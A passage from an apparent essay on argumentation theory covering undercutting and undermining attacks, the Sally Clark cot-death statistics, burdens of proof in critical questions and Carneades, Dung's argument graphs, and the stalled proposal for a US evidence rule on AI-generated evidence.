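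The two systems differ mainly in what happens after a successful complaint. Under GRADE, the evidence gets a lower rating but stays in, so a panel with nothing better can still act on it. A judge who applies Rule 702 either admits the opinion or excludes it. Exclusion gives weak evidence no weight at all, which the complaint usually doesn't justify. The usual defence is that jurors may give an impressive expert too much credit, and a judge cannot easily tell them to give her opinion only a little weight. The manager is making her own decision and has no jury to protect, so she would do better to follow GRADE and give the call-centre trial some weight.

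### Evidence from machines

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, not software. If a party offers a program's conclusion directly, or through someone who, as Furman puts it, merely "pressed the button", it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the program was reliable. The Advisory Committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence to meet the Rule 702 requirements whenever the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions the committee's example of a diagnostic program reporting that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

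One fault listed in the committee's note on the rule is "function creep", the use of a program for a purpose its makers did not intend. This is an applicability problem. A program that detects tumours accurately in scans from one hospital may do badly on scans from another's machines, much as the Ctrip result may not hold for programmers.

The proposal has stalled. The public comment period ended in February 2026 after two hearings. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments. Some lawyers told the committee that courts were already accepting such evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Others thought it was too early for a rule. According to National Law Review, trial lawyers feared the draft would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and some critics said poorer litigants could not afford the experts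 it would require. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a long letter in which the Justice Department argued that existing rules were enough.

In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule instead of sending it forward. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The requirements about data, methods and their application would stay the same. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

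When the committee returned to the subject in Boston on 15 October, its panel of experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The redraft doesn't make this easy, since it defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That would cover a language model that gives advice on home working, and arguably also a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. On 3 November, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a lawyer who faces a program's conclusion offered without an expert witness can still object that the program was never tested on cases like her client's, but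 she cannot count on the judge to apply Rule 702.

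## Whether every attack is an attack on a premise

A critic who undercuts an argument accepts its premises and denies that they support the conclusion in this case. But perhaps the arguer also relied on an unstated premise, that the case was normal, and the critic has denied that premise. If so, undercutting is a kind of undermining.

### The reduction

Take someone who sees that an object looks red and infers that it is red. The argument for the reduction runs as follows:

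1. Any defeasible step becomes deductive if we add the premise that nothing is abnormal here. If the object looks red and nothing is abnormal, it is red.
2. Any fact that undercuts the original step contradicts the added premise. If a red light is shining on the object, something is abnormal.
3. An argument that a premise is false is an undermining attack.
4. So every undercutting attack is an undermining attack.

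Modgil and Prakken point out that rebutting attacks can also be treated as attacks on premises. When we infer that John was in Holland Park because we saw him there, we assume that our eyes were working normally. Jan's report that he met John in Amsterdam would then count against that assumption instead of against our conclusion.

Some formal systems are built on this idea. In assumption-based argumentation, every rule is deductive and critics can attack only assumptions. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, describe a proof by Dung and Thang that a simplified ASPIC+ translates into such a system. For each defeasible rule from p to q, Dung and Thang write a deductive one:

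d, p, not-¬q → q

Here d is the assumption that the rule applies, and not-¬q is the assumption that nobody has established the opposite of q. An undercutting attack targets d, while a rebutting attack establishes ¬q and so removes not-¬q. Both systems accept the same conclusions. The proof covers only cases in which no argument is stronger than another, and nobody has extended it to the rest.

### What "nothing is abnormal" means

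The reduction works only if some version of the added premise both makes the step deductive and contradicts an undercutting fact. Such a version is surprisingly hard to find.

The premise might be a list: no red light is shining, the viewer isn't wearing tinted glasses, and so on. Nobody can finish such a list, and the exceptions have exceptions of their own, since a red light makes no difference if it is too dim to affect how things look. If the list leaves anything out, the step is still defeasible, and a critic who finds the missing item has undercut the step.

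The premise might instead be the bare conditional "if it looks red, it is red". This makes the step deductive, but a red light does not contradict the conditional. In ordinary logic, a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. To refute this one, the critic would have to show that the object looks red but is not red, which is a rebutting attack, and the red light gives her no reason to think the object is not red.

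A third version works, in which the added premise is "it would not look red unless it were red". Together with "it looks red", this premise entails that the object is red. The red light is a reason to deny the premise, even if the object happens to be red. But by Pollock's definition, an undercutting defeater gives a reason to deny this same statement. The reductionist has written the inferential step down as a premise, and the critic attacks it with the same facts as before. Dung and Thang's d is similar, because it is the sentence already used in ASPIC+ to state that a rule applies.

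Attacks on the added premise, "nothing is abnormal", also work differently from attacks on other premises. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, argue that an undercutting attack, unlike an ordinary undermining one, should succeed even if it is weaker than its target, because it already gives a reason not to draw the inference. The same holds for attacks on defaults such as "no train is coming". The reductionist can count "nothing is abnormal" as such a default, but she then has to distinguish two kinds of premise, much as her opponent distinguishes premises from steps.

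### Rules that run backwards

A deductive conditional "if P then Q" implies "if not Q, then not P". Modgil and Prakken use the generalisation that men usually have no beard to show the trouble this causes. Written as a deductive conditional, it implies that people with beards are usually not men, which is false.

To see what has gone wrong, suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Fifty of its 500 men have beards, and none of its women do.

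| Statement | How often it holds |
|---|---|
| A man has no beard | 450 of 500 men (90%) |
| "If this person is a man, he has no beard" | 950 of 1,000 adults (95%) |
| "If this person has a beard, this person is not a man" | 950 of 1,000 adults (95%) |
| A bearded person is not a man | 0 of 50 bearded people (0%) |

The two conditionals are false only of the 50 bearded men, so they hold equally often. The reversed one holds often because hardly anyone has a beard. A defeasible rule is roughly a claim that Q is probable given P, as in the first row, and we can't infer anything about the last row from that claim.

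Adding a normality premise does not remove the problem. If a man has no beard when nothing is abnormal, then a bearded person is not a man when nothing is abnormal. It is sensible to treat a bearded man as an exception and give up the assumption of normality, but the logic equally allows us to keep that assumption and give up the belief that he is a man.

The same choice arises with Tweety, whose being a penguin was originally an axiom and so could not be disputed. Modgil and Prakken change the example so that we have only observed that he looks like a penguin, and we assume that the observation was normal. Someone can then use the default assumption that Tweety is a normal bird to argue that the observation was faulty. To block this, we have to trust the observation more than the assumption that Tweety is normal. That is reasonable here, but critics call it ad hoc because there is no general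 principle for deciding which assumption to trust more. If we use defeasible rules instead of assumptions, nobody can construct the argument against the observation.

The reductionist has two good replies. One is that people often reason backwards from a generalisation, and are right to. In an example from Modgil and Prakken, the police reason that if a suspect had been at the scene, they would have found his DNA. They have not found it, so presumably he wasn't there. Modgil and Prakken accept this inference as long as it is defeasible, so they too need some account of when one may reason backwards from a rule.

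Her better reply is that Dung and Thang's rules work in only one direction. Their rule leads from "he is a man" and the two assumptions to "he has no beard", but no rule leads from "he has a beard" to "he is not a man". So the problem of the beards counts against writing generalisations as conditionals of classical logic, not against the reduction as such.

### Carroll's tortoise

In 1895, Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two premises:

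- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise refuses to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles protests that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this down as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still refuses Z. Achilles now needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. However many premises he adds, the Tortoise can ask for another.

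The usual lesson is that an argument cannot consist only of premises, because somebody has to draw the conclusion. ASPIC+ accordingly keeps its rules separate from the language of its premises.

The reductionist can agree with Carroll. She says that every argument can end in a deductive step, and that nobody can undercut such a step. Carroll's Tortoise refuses to take one, but he has no evidence that it fails. The regress does rule out one motive for the reduction, the thought that an arguer ought to state everything her argument relies on. Nobody can do that, so leaving out "nothing is abnormal" is not in itself a fault.

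### What the reduction achieves

The reductionist's strongest remaining argument is practical. A system with only one kind of attack is simpler, and it can use existing software for assumption-based argumentation. Writing the assumptions down can also help a critic. If the model's argument had to include the assumption "programmers' output depends on the same conditions as call-centre staff's", the manager would see at once what to question.

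Modgil and Prakken reply that translations of this kind are common in logic and rarely make the original useless. We can define "and", "or" and "if" in terms of a single connective, but nobody proposes using only that one, because even simple statements would become long and hard to read.

Modgil and Prakken also think the reduction misdescribes how people reason. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. They observe that these statements don't contradict each other, so someone can accept them all and leave open whether Nixon was a pacifist. On the reductionist's account, that person assumed Nixon was both a normal Quaker and a normal Republican, found that this was impossible, and had to withdraw something. That account isn't wrong, but it attributes an inconsistency to someone who may never have believed anything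 inconsistent.

So we can redraw any undercutting attack as an attack on a premise. The distinction is still useful, because the critic has to know whether she is disputing a fact the arguer cited or the use the arguer made of it.

### How evidence attacks change class

An attack on evidence can easily be reclassified as an attack on a premise, even without a premise about normality. Suppose a critic has reason to think that someone at Ctrip altered the call records. If the argument is modelled with the premise "Ctrip's staff performed 13% better at home", her doubt concerns that premise. Giovannelli and Kent's CHAL classifies all such challenges as undermining. This classification fits poorly because altered records do not show that the premise is false.

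The model's argument could instead include the step from "Bloom and colleagues reported the gain" to "the gain occurred". The finding would then be an intermediate conclusion, and the critic's doubt would undercut that step. This longer version fits her objection better because it includes the inference she disputes.

The same is true of the sample and of applicability:

| The critic's point | If the model states the disputed claim as a premise | If the model infers it or leaves it out |
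|---|---|---|
| Source: someone altered the records | Challenges "Ctrip's staff performed 13% better at home" | Undercuts the step from the report to the finding |
| Sample: only volunteers took part | Challenges "home working raises call-centre staff's output by 13%" | Undercuts the step from 249 volunteers to call-centre staff in general |
| Applicability: our programmers' homes are noisy | Undermines line 2, that our staff would share the conditions | Undercuts the step from Ctrip to our programmers |

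Modgil and Prakken show that a critic can attack a single report at several points. A witness, Bob, says he remembers seeing John in Holland Park. We infer that Bob does remember it, then that he saw John, and then that John was there. If Bob is dishonest, the first step fails. If he has since seen John's picture in a newspaper, his memory may be distorted, which undercuts the second. Bad eyesight would undercut the third.

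The first step uses one of Walton's schemes, whose premises are that a person is in a position to know something and that he asserts it. Modgil and Prakken therefore treat doubts about whether Bob is in a position to know, or about what he said, as undermining, and doubts about his honesty as undercutting. But they could have added "Bob is honest" as a third premise, and doubts about his honesty would then count as undermining too. Either way, the critic would need the same evidence about Bob. Sorting evidence attacks by source, sample and applicability is therefore safer, because these labels describe what the critic has to investigate and do not depend on how anyone sets out the argument.

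### The statistics against Sally Clark

In November 1999, an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in 1996 at 11 weeks old and Harry in 1998 at 8 weeks. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) records the statistical evidence about cot death that the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow gave for the prosecution. Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is the death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause.

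Meadow used a government-funded study in which the chance of a cot death was 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors (a young mother, a smoker in the household and no wage earner). He multiplied this by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two cot deaths. He told the jury that this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years, and compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National four years running.

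We can set out the argument like this:

1. The chance that a baby in such a family will die of cot death is 1 in 8,543.
2. One cot death in a family does not make another more likely.
3. So the chance of two cot deaths in such a family is about 1 in 73 million.
4. So Clark almost certainly murdered her sons.

Meadow did not infer line 4 from the figure alone, and the judge warned the jury against convicting on statistics. But in 2003 the appeal judges thought that giving the jury the figure was "tantamount to saying" that one could be just about sure of murder.

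#### The reference group

A critic of line 1 can object to the group Meadow compared the Clarks with. The three factors all put the family at low risk, but boys die of cot death more often than girls, and both babies were boys. The study included a warning that its figures did not allow for other factors that might run in families. Its figure for all families was about 1 in 1,300, which would give 1 in 1.7 million when squared.

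This objection undermines line 1 if we read the line as a claim about the Clarks' own risk. If we read it as a statistic about a group, the statistic may be accurate, and the objection undercuts the step from the group to the Clarks. The objection doesn't show what the family's true risk was on either reading.

#### Independence

Meadow needed line 2, which was unstated, to square the figure, because the chance of two cot deaths is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of a second *given the first*. Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* reported that the Royal Statistical Society (2001), in a statement about the case, called the calculation "statistically invalid" unless cot deaths arise independently within families, which would have to be established from data. The society thought independence unlikely, since a family might carry an unknown genetic or environmental risk.

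Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, later estimated that a cot death is 5 to 10 times as likely in a family that has already had one. Applying this to Meadow's figure raises the chance of two cot deaths to between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 7 million. The appeal judges made a simpler argument, based on a health service programme that supported parents after a cot death, which Clark had taken part in. If the figure of 1 in 73 million were right, the programme would be guarding against a risk that the health service could safely ignore.

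Once we add line 2, line 3 follows by arithmetic, and the objection undermines a premise. The reductionist's method works well here because independence, unlike "nothing is abnormal", is a definite claim that researchers can test.

At the first appeal, in 2000, the judges thought the exact number did not matter, because the prosecution needed only the broad point that two cot deaths are very rare. They were right that 1 in 7 million is still very rare. The larger mistake is in what a jury might infer from that rarity.

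#### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence, and the two can be very different. *Conviction by mathematical error?* (Watkins, 2000) mentions a DNA case in which the chance of a random match was 1 in 20 million. In a country of about 60 million, roughly three people would match. If the DNA were the only evidence, the defendant would probably be innocent, since two other people would fit it equally well.

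The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies suggests that the fallacy is tempting because DNA cases usually include other evidence against the defendant, which makes a rare match very powerful. It adds that Clark's case lacked such evidence. This is slightly overstated, since the jury also heard medical evidence of injuries, although the doctors disagreed about it.

In Clark's case, the jury already knew that two babies had died. Two cot deaths in one family are rare, but so are two murders, and the jury needed to compare them. Let M be two murders, S two cot deaths and E the medical evidence. Then

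P(M | E) / P(S | E) = [P(M) / P(S)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | S)].

The 1 in 73 million figure was an estimate of P(S), and nobody gave the jury an estimate of P(M). Hill was certain that the prosecution's statistic was scandalously misleading, according to Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*. He estimated both probabilities and concluded that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by about 9 to 1. If these were the only possible explanations, the chance of murder would be 10% before the jury heard any medical evidence. To raise it to 99%, the medical findings would have to be about 890 times as likely after two murders as after two cot deaths.

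Hill's ratio is uncertain because few families lose two babies, and officials may have recorded some murders as cot deaths or the reverse. But the step to line 4 is faulty whatever the true ratio is, because it uses only one of the two chances.

The step is invalid if it is read as a deduction. If it is read as a defeasible inference, the rarity of double murder undercuts it, because the jury can no longer treat the rarity of double cot death as a reason to believe in murder. Hill's ratio also rebuts line 4, because before the medical evidence is considered, the ratio is a reason to think that Clark did not murder her sons. A reductionist could repair the step by adding the premise that double murder is far more common than double cot death. This would at least expose the problem, since the prosecution had no evidence for that premise.

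Line 4 also leaves out other explanations. Most of the doctors agreed that Harry's death was not a true cot death. But a baby can die of other natural causes, such as an infection, so ruling out two cot deaths would not have left murder as the only possibility.

The fallacy is easy to commit, and the Court of Appeal did so in 2003 when it wrote that if one of the deaths was not a cot death, the chance that the other was a cot death was 1 in 8,543. That figure is the chance that a living baby will die of cot death. A baby who has already died suddenly is far more likely to have been a victim of cot death. The judges got it right in the next paragraph, where they said the figure could not help identify whether a particular death was one of the rare cases.

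#### The expert's field

One objection to Meadow's figure is that he was an expert on children's health and not on statistics. Walton's scheme for expert opinion includes the premise that the statement belongs to the expert's subject, so in that scheme the objection undermines a premise. If the jury reasoned only that the figure was right because an eminent professor had given it, the objection undercuts their inference. The objection doesn't show that the figure is wrong in either case, because a paediatrician can still calculate correctly.

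At the first appeal, the judges rejected the complaint that Meadow had testified outside his expertise, reasoning that he had based his own conclusions on the medical evidence. This does not answer the complaint, because the jurors also heard the figure and may have relied on it more than he did. Green (2002), the president of the Royal Statistical Society, asked in a letter that only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence in court.

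#### The appeal in 2003

The first appeal failed. The judges accepted that the figure was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but they thought the rest of the case was overwhelming. Clark's supporters then discovered laboratory results that the pathologist, Alan Williams, had not disclosed to either side's lawyers. Tests had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in Harry's cerebrospinal fluid, which is normally sterile.

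Williams had said there was no evidence of acute infection, and the results undermined that premise. Another pathologist, Professor Morris, went further and concluded that an infection had probably killed Harry, which rebutted the claim of murder. Doctors whom the prosecution consulted disagreed. The appeal judges did not decide who was right, but they found that the jury might have reached a different verdict if it had known of the results. They quashed both convictions in January 2003, mainly on this ground.

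The statistics were Clark's second ground of appeal, and the judges heard only brief argument about them. They wrote that, with full argument, they would "in all probability" have allowed the appeal on that ground too. They could not know how much the figure had influenced the jury, but they suspected that the Grand National comparison had a major effect.

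## Who must answer a challenge

A critic could challenge Meadow's figure for two cot deaths just by asking how he knew the deaths were independent, since he had cited no data on this. Asking whether Harry might have had an infection would have achieved much less, because in practice the pathologist's denial stood until Clark's supporters found the laboratory results.

The two objections differ in who has the burden of proof. Whoever has it must give reasons or lose the point. Critics and arguers often disagree about who that is, and the answer can decide a dispute in which neither side knows much.

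### Schemes and their questions

Argumentation theorists mostly study this problem through argumentation schemes, such as Walton's scheme for expert opinion. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) reports that Walton's 1996 book describes about thirty schemes and gives each a set of critical questions. An argument that fits a scheme normally creates a presumption, meaning the other side should accept the conclusion for now unless it can object.

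The scheme for practical reasoning, for example, leads from a goal to an action. The company wants its programmers to finish more work, and letting them work from home would achieve this, so it should let them. Walton and Godden (2005) list five questions for such arguments in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*. Are there other ways to reach the goal? Is the proposed action the best way, or at least an acceptable one? Is it possible? Does it have bad side effects? Does the goal conflict with other goals?

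Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, trace critical questions to Johnson and Blair's test of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. Each question concerns a typical way that arguments of one kind fail that test. Since arguments can also fail in other ways, an arguer might answer every question on the list and still have a bad argument.

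### Two theories of the burden

In his 1996 book, Walton held that any appropriate critical question shifts the burden of proof back to the arguer. The argument fails if she has no answer and recovers if she has a good one. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, call this the shifting burden theory. Under the rival backup evidence theory, a question has no effect until the questioner supports the doubt behind it with some evidence.

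The philosopher Robert Pinto defended something close to the second view. He thought of critical questions as signposts that show a critic where to look for evidence, and denied that merely asking one has any force. He also noticed that answering one can take very little. If the manager asks whether there are other ways to raise output, the model can say that it knows of none and ask her to suggest one, which leaves her to think of an alternative.

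Godden and Walton agree with Pinto about some questions but not all, and they add that the same question can be asked with or without implying a claim. "Is there another way to raise output?" may be just a request for information. "Couldn't we just soundproof the office?" implies that soundproofing would work, and the manager must support that claim like any other.

Grammar doesn't reliably show which kind of question someone is asking. "Did Liang alter the call records?" contains no claim, but nobody would ask it except as an accusation. If the question alone were enough to suspend the argument, the manager could accuse Liang without taking responsibility for the accusation.

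### Expert opinion as a test

Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, apply the two theories to a medical examiner who testifies that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. If the defence asks what her qualifications are or what evidence she has for the match, the prosecution must answer, because anyone who relies on her opinion assumes she has both. Walton and Gordon think that four of the six expert-opinion questions "do damage just by being asked". The other two ask whether the expert is trustworthy and whether other experts agree with her. The defence must support these with evidence of bias or dishonesty, or with an expert who disagrees.

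So neither theory can be right about all six questions. If the shifting burden theory were true of every question, a lawyer could suspend any expert's testimony by asking whether she was honest. Under the backup evidence theory, the lawyer would have to prove that an expert nobody had heard of had no qualifications before anyone needed to show that she had some.

Gordon and colleagues justify the different treatment partly by what each side can reasonably be expected to prove. A critic can show that an expert once lied, but nobody can prove that she never has. They also appeal to the principle that the side with better access to the evidence should produce it. These two reasons can conflict. Suppose a company secretly pays an expert who praises its product. A critic would need to prove only one payment, but the company has the bank records. The principle of access implies that the company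 should have to say whether it paid her, even though the question is about her trustworthiness.

### Three kinds of premise in Carneades

Carneades, a computer model named after an ancient Greek sceptic, lets its users choose between the two theories for each question separately. Gordon and colleagues turn critical questions into extra premises and distinguish three kinds:

- The arguer must support an ordinary premise even if nobody questions it.
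- An assumption stands until somebody questions it, and then the arguer must support it.
- An exception is a statement that would defeat the argument if it were true, and the critic must support it.

This is a special sense of "assumption". Line 2 of the working-from-home argument is an assumption in the usual sense because it cites no support, but a user of Carneades could class it as an ordinary premise and require support for it from the start.

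The first two kinds differ in what happens when the other side says nothing. In an example from Dutch civil law, a man claims to have a contract because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. He must give evidence of both, even if the defendant stays silent. Once he has done so, for instance by calling witnesses, the court must accept his factual claims unless the defendant disputes them.

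Carneades also keeps track of what has happened to each statement during the dispute:

| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has used it in an argument | Needs support | Stands | Defeats the argument only if supported |
| Someone has questioned it | Needs support | Needs support | Defeats the argument only if supported |
| The parties or a judge have accepted it | Stands | Stands | Defeats the argument |
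| The parties or a judge have rejected it | Fails | Fails | Has no effect |

The first two rows differ only for assumptions, so a question alone affects only assumptions. When a critic asks about an unsupported ordinary premise, the arguer already had to support it, and asking about an exception changes nothing by itself.

In Gordon and colleagues' version of the expert-opinion scheme, the ordinary premises are that the person is an expert in the field and that she made the statement. The assumptions are that she is credible and has evidence for the statement. The exceptions are that she is unreliable or disagrees with other experts.

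#### How much support is enough

Carneades sets a separate standard of proof for each statement. The lowest, a "scintilla of evidence", requires one argument whose premises all hold. A higher standard requires an argument stronger than every opposing argument.

Gordon and colleagues use a murder trial to show why this matters. The prosecution has established that the accused killed someone with malice. Self-defence is an exception, so the accused must produce some evidence for it, and he calls a witness who says the victim attacked him with a knife. Another witness then says the accused had time to run away. If the two witnesses are equally convincing, his plea stands, because in a criminal trial he has only the burden of production, the duty to put some evidence forward. The prosecution has the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the jury that he did not act in self-defence. If the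 victim's family sued him in a civil court, he would have both burdens, and evenly balanced evidence would not be enough.

American lawyers disagree about how much evidence a critic needs to defeat a presumption. In a case that Walton and Gordon discuss, a man falls on a dark staircase and sues the building's owner, who says she wrote to tell him the lights were broken. The law presumes that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrives. The man testifies that he checks his post every day and never received it. On the "bursting bubble" theory, any evidence against a presumption can defeat it, so a jury can set it aside on his testimony alone. On the rival theory, he must show it is more likely than not that the letter never arrived.

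### What each question is about

*Dialectical argumentation with argumentation schemes* (Verheij, 2003) sorts critical questions into four groups by the part of the argument they target. The table applies these groups to the working-from-home argument.

| Target | Example | Attack it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A premise | Do our programmers have quiet homes? | Undermining |
| An exception to the scheme | Do programmers depend on one another more than call-centre staff do? | Undercutting |
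| A condition for using the scheme | Can we measure output in the two jobs in the same way? | Undercutting |
| Other arguments about the conclusion | Did our teams finish less when they worked from home last year? | Rebutting |

Verheij points out that people can ask about premises and other arguments under any scheme, so there is no need to list those questions for each one. Gordon and colleagues reply that this is true in a logic whose premises are given in advance, but that in a conversation someone still has to decide whether silence about a premise counts as accepting it.

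His sorting also suggests who should answer a challenge. In his formal system, the arguer has to supply the premises and conditions. The critic has to support an exception for it to have any effect, and also has to supply any argument against the conclusion.

Anyone can rewrite a condition as an exception. The rule behind the model's argument might be "If the staff have quiet homes, what worked at Ctrip will work here," or it might be "What worked at Ctrip will work here, unless the staff have noisy homes." The two rules give the same result when we know whether the homes are quiet. If nobody knows, the arguer loses under the first rule and the critic loses under the second. Gordon and colleagues accept that choosing between them is a matter of policy. Carneades can apply the choice consistently, but its users still have to defend it. The first rule is fairer here because the arguer is recommending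 a change and should have found out about the homes.

### An exchange with the model

Both kinds of burden appear in the following exchange. Someone who only asks a question is not committed to any claim. In Carneades' terms, line 2 is an assumption and bias among the Ctrip researchers is an exception.

| Move | Manager's commitments | Model's commitments | Who must speak next |
|---|---|---|---|
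| The model gives its argument | None | Lines 1, 2 and 3 | The manager, if she objects |
| The manager asks whether the Ctrip researchers were biased | None | Lines 1, 2 and 3 | The model, but a short answer will do |
| The model says it knows of no sign that they distorted the results | None | Lines 1, 2 and 3; no known distortion | The manager, with a reason or a new question |
| The manager says that one of them co-founded Ctrip | Liang had an interest | Unchanged | The model |
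| The model says that they assigned staff by birthday and reported an unwelcome finding about promotions | Liang had an interest | As before, plus these two facts | The manager |
| The manager accepts line 1 and asks how the model knows that her staff share Ctrip's conditions | Liang had an interest; line 1 | Unchanged | The model |
| The model says it has no information about their homes and withdraws lines 2 and 3 | Unchanged | Line 1; no known distortion; the two facts | Nobody |

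The manager's question about bias achieved nothing until she added a fact about Liang, but her question about the staff's conditions ended the argument without any facts from her. She never said her programmers' homes were noisy, so she did not have to produce her survey.

The model might instead have answered that most programmers do have quiet homes. Walton and Godden say that once the arguer has answered, the questioner has to show what is wrong with the answer. This rule is reasonable when the questioner asks whether there are other ways to raise output, since an honest arguer may only be able to say "none that I know of". The rule is too generous here, because the model's answer only repeats line 2. Carneades handles this case better, because it accepts a questioned assumption only if the arguer gives an argument for it.

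If the manager had said nothing, her position would depend on the kind of conversation. In some discussions, as Walton and Godden explain, anyone who lets an argument pass must accept its conclusion, so silence would commit her to line 3. In court, by contrast, a lawyer can safely ignore the other side's argument, because the jury may draw its conclusion but does not have to. The manager was also wise to ask about bias first if the rules would not let her later withdraw her acceptance of line 1.

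### Unlimited questions and banned questions

If every question shifted the burden, a critic could stall any argument. Each answer contains at least one new statement that she can question in turn, so the arguer would always have another question to answer. She needs no knowledge of the subject. Using standard templates and a language model, Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected an average of 22 questions per passage for passages of around 740 characters. A critic can ask in a few seconds whether anyone altered Ctrip's call records, but an auditor might need weeks to find out. The questioning would stall good and bad arguments alike, so it would not help anyone tell them apart.

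Banning bare questions would have the opposite fault, because line 2 would stand until the manager proved that her staff did not share Ctrip's conditions. Without her survey she would lose the point, even though the model had no information about their homes. Arguers would also have less reason to cite evidence, since a critic can look for faults in a published trial but would find it almost impossible to refute a claim that cites nothing and is hard to check.

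Walton and Godden propose that questioning should stop when one side cannot meet the burden it has at that moment. If the manager has received a real answer, she can't just ask "why?" again but has to say what is wrong with it. Carneades has no rules about turns or when to stop, so whoever runs the discussion sets them. But it lets the parties or a judge settle a statement by accepting it, after which another question has no effect.

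Such a settlement holds only for the information the parties have at the time. The manager accepted line 1 after hearing how the researchers had run the trial. She would have a good reason to reopen the matter if she later learned that someone had altered the call records, but not if she had merely thought of another question.

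## What a successful attack leaves standing

When the model withdraws line 3, the manager has only removed its reason for concluding that her programmers would be more productive at home, and she still doesn't know whether they would be.

If she undermines the argument by refuting line 2, or undercuts it by showing that the step to line 3 fails for people who work in teams, line 3 loses its support but may still be true. A rebutting attack gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. If her teams finished less when they worked from home last year, that would count against line 3 even if there had been no trial at Ctrip.

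A successful rebuttal usually leaves the premises intact, because there can be good reasons for a conclusion and better reasons against it. But if the step is deductive, evidence against the conclusion also counts against the premises. In the case against Sally Clark, the figure of 1 in 73 million followed from its premises by arithmetic, so any evidence that the true risk was higher was also evidence that at least one premise was false, though it did not show which one.

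### Refuted arguments and refuted conclusions

Suppose a critic shows that the argument for Priya having a quiet home is invalid, and then concludes that her home must be noisy. Logicians call this mistake the argument from fallacy. The critic has reasoned that a good argument would make the conclusion true, and this argument is bad, so the conclusion is false. Someone could reason in the same way that rain makes the grass wet and it isn't raining, so the grass is dry, when a sprinkler may have wet it.

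Arguers make the same mistake when they treat defeating an objection as support for their claim. Pointing out that only ten programmers answered the manager's survey weakens her case against line 2 but gives her no reason to believe it.

The mistake is tempting because people often argue for surprising claims, which go back to being improbable once they lose their support.

A bad argument can also be evidence against its conclusion. If a lawyer has had a year to prepare and can offer only a forged letter, she probably couldn't find anything better. A critic who draws that inference needs to know how hard the arguer looked and whether good evidence would have been easy to find. The inference is weaker when a model answered in a few seconds, because it may not have searched for evidence at all.

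Removing support can still win a dispute. The prosecution had the burden of proving that Clark murdered her sons, so the appeal judges could quash her convictions without deciding how the boys had died. The manager, however, has to choose a policy whether or not the model's argument succeeds, so she needs to know what to believe about line 3.

### Dung's graph of arguments

It becomes harder to work out what survives when other arguments attack the attackers. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a method that ignores what the arguments are about. We draw each argument as a point and draw an arrow from one argument to another if the first defeats the second. Modgil and Prakken set out the definitions as follows:

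- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it defeats another.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set contains a defeater for each argument that defeats it.
- A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains all and only the arguments acceptable with respect to it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.

To find the grounded extension of a small graph, we accept every argument that nothing defeats and reject whatever those arguments defeat. We then accept any argument if we have rejected all of its defeaters, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. Any arguments that remain are undecided.

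Take the argument that a wall is red because it looks red. A second argument, that a red lamp is shining on the wall, defeats it, so we accept the second and reject the first. Then somebody points out that the power is off. Nothing defeats this third argument, so we accept it, reject the argument about the lamp, and accept the first argument again.

Rejecting an argument in this way does not provide an argument for the opposite conclusion. While we believed there was a lamp, the graph contained no argument that the wall was another colour, so we had no grounds for saying that it was.

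If two arguments defeat each other and nothing else defeats either, the grounded extension contains neither. Modgil and Prakken also describe preferred extensions, the largest complete extensions. Here there are two, each containing one of the arguments, so a bolder reasoner could adopt either view. The grounded extension suits the manager better if she wants to believe only what the arguments settle.

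### When an attack counts as a defeat

Dung's method does not say where the arrows come from. ASPIC+ supplies them by distinguishing an attack, which is a conflict between two arguments, from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, restates the conditions compactly:

- An undercutting attack always succeeds.
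- A rebutting attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than the argument for the conclusion it denies.
- An undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than the premise it denies.

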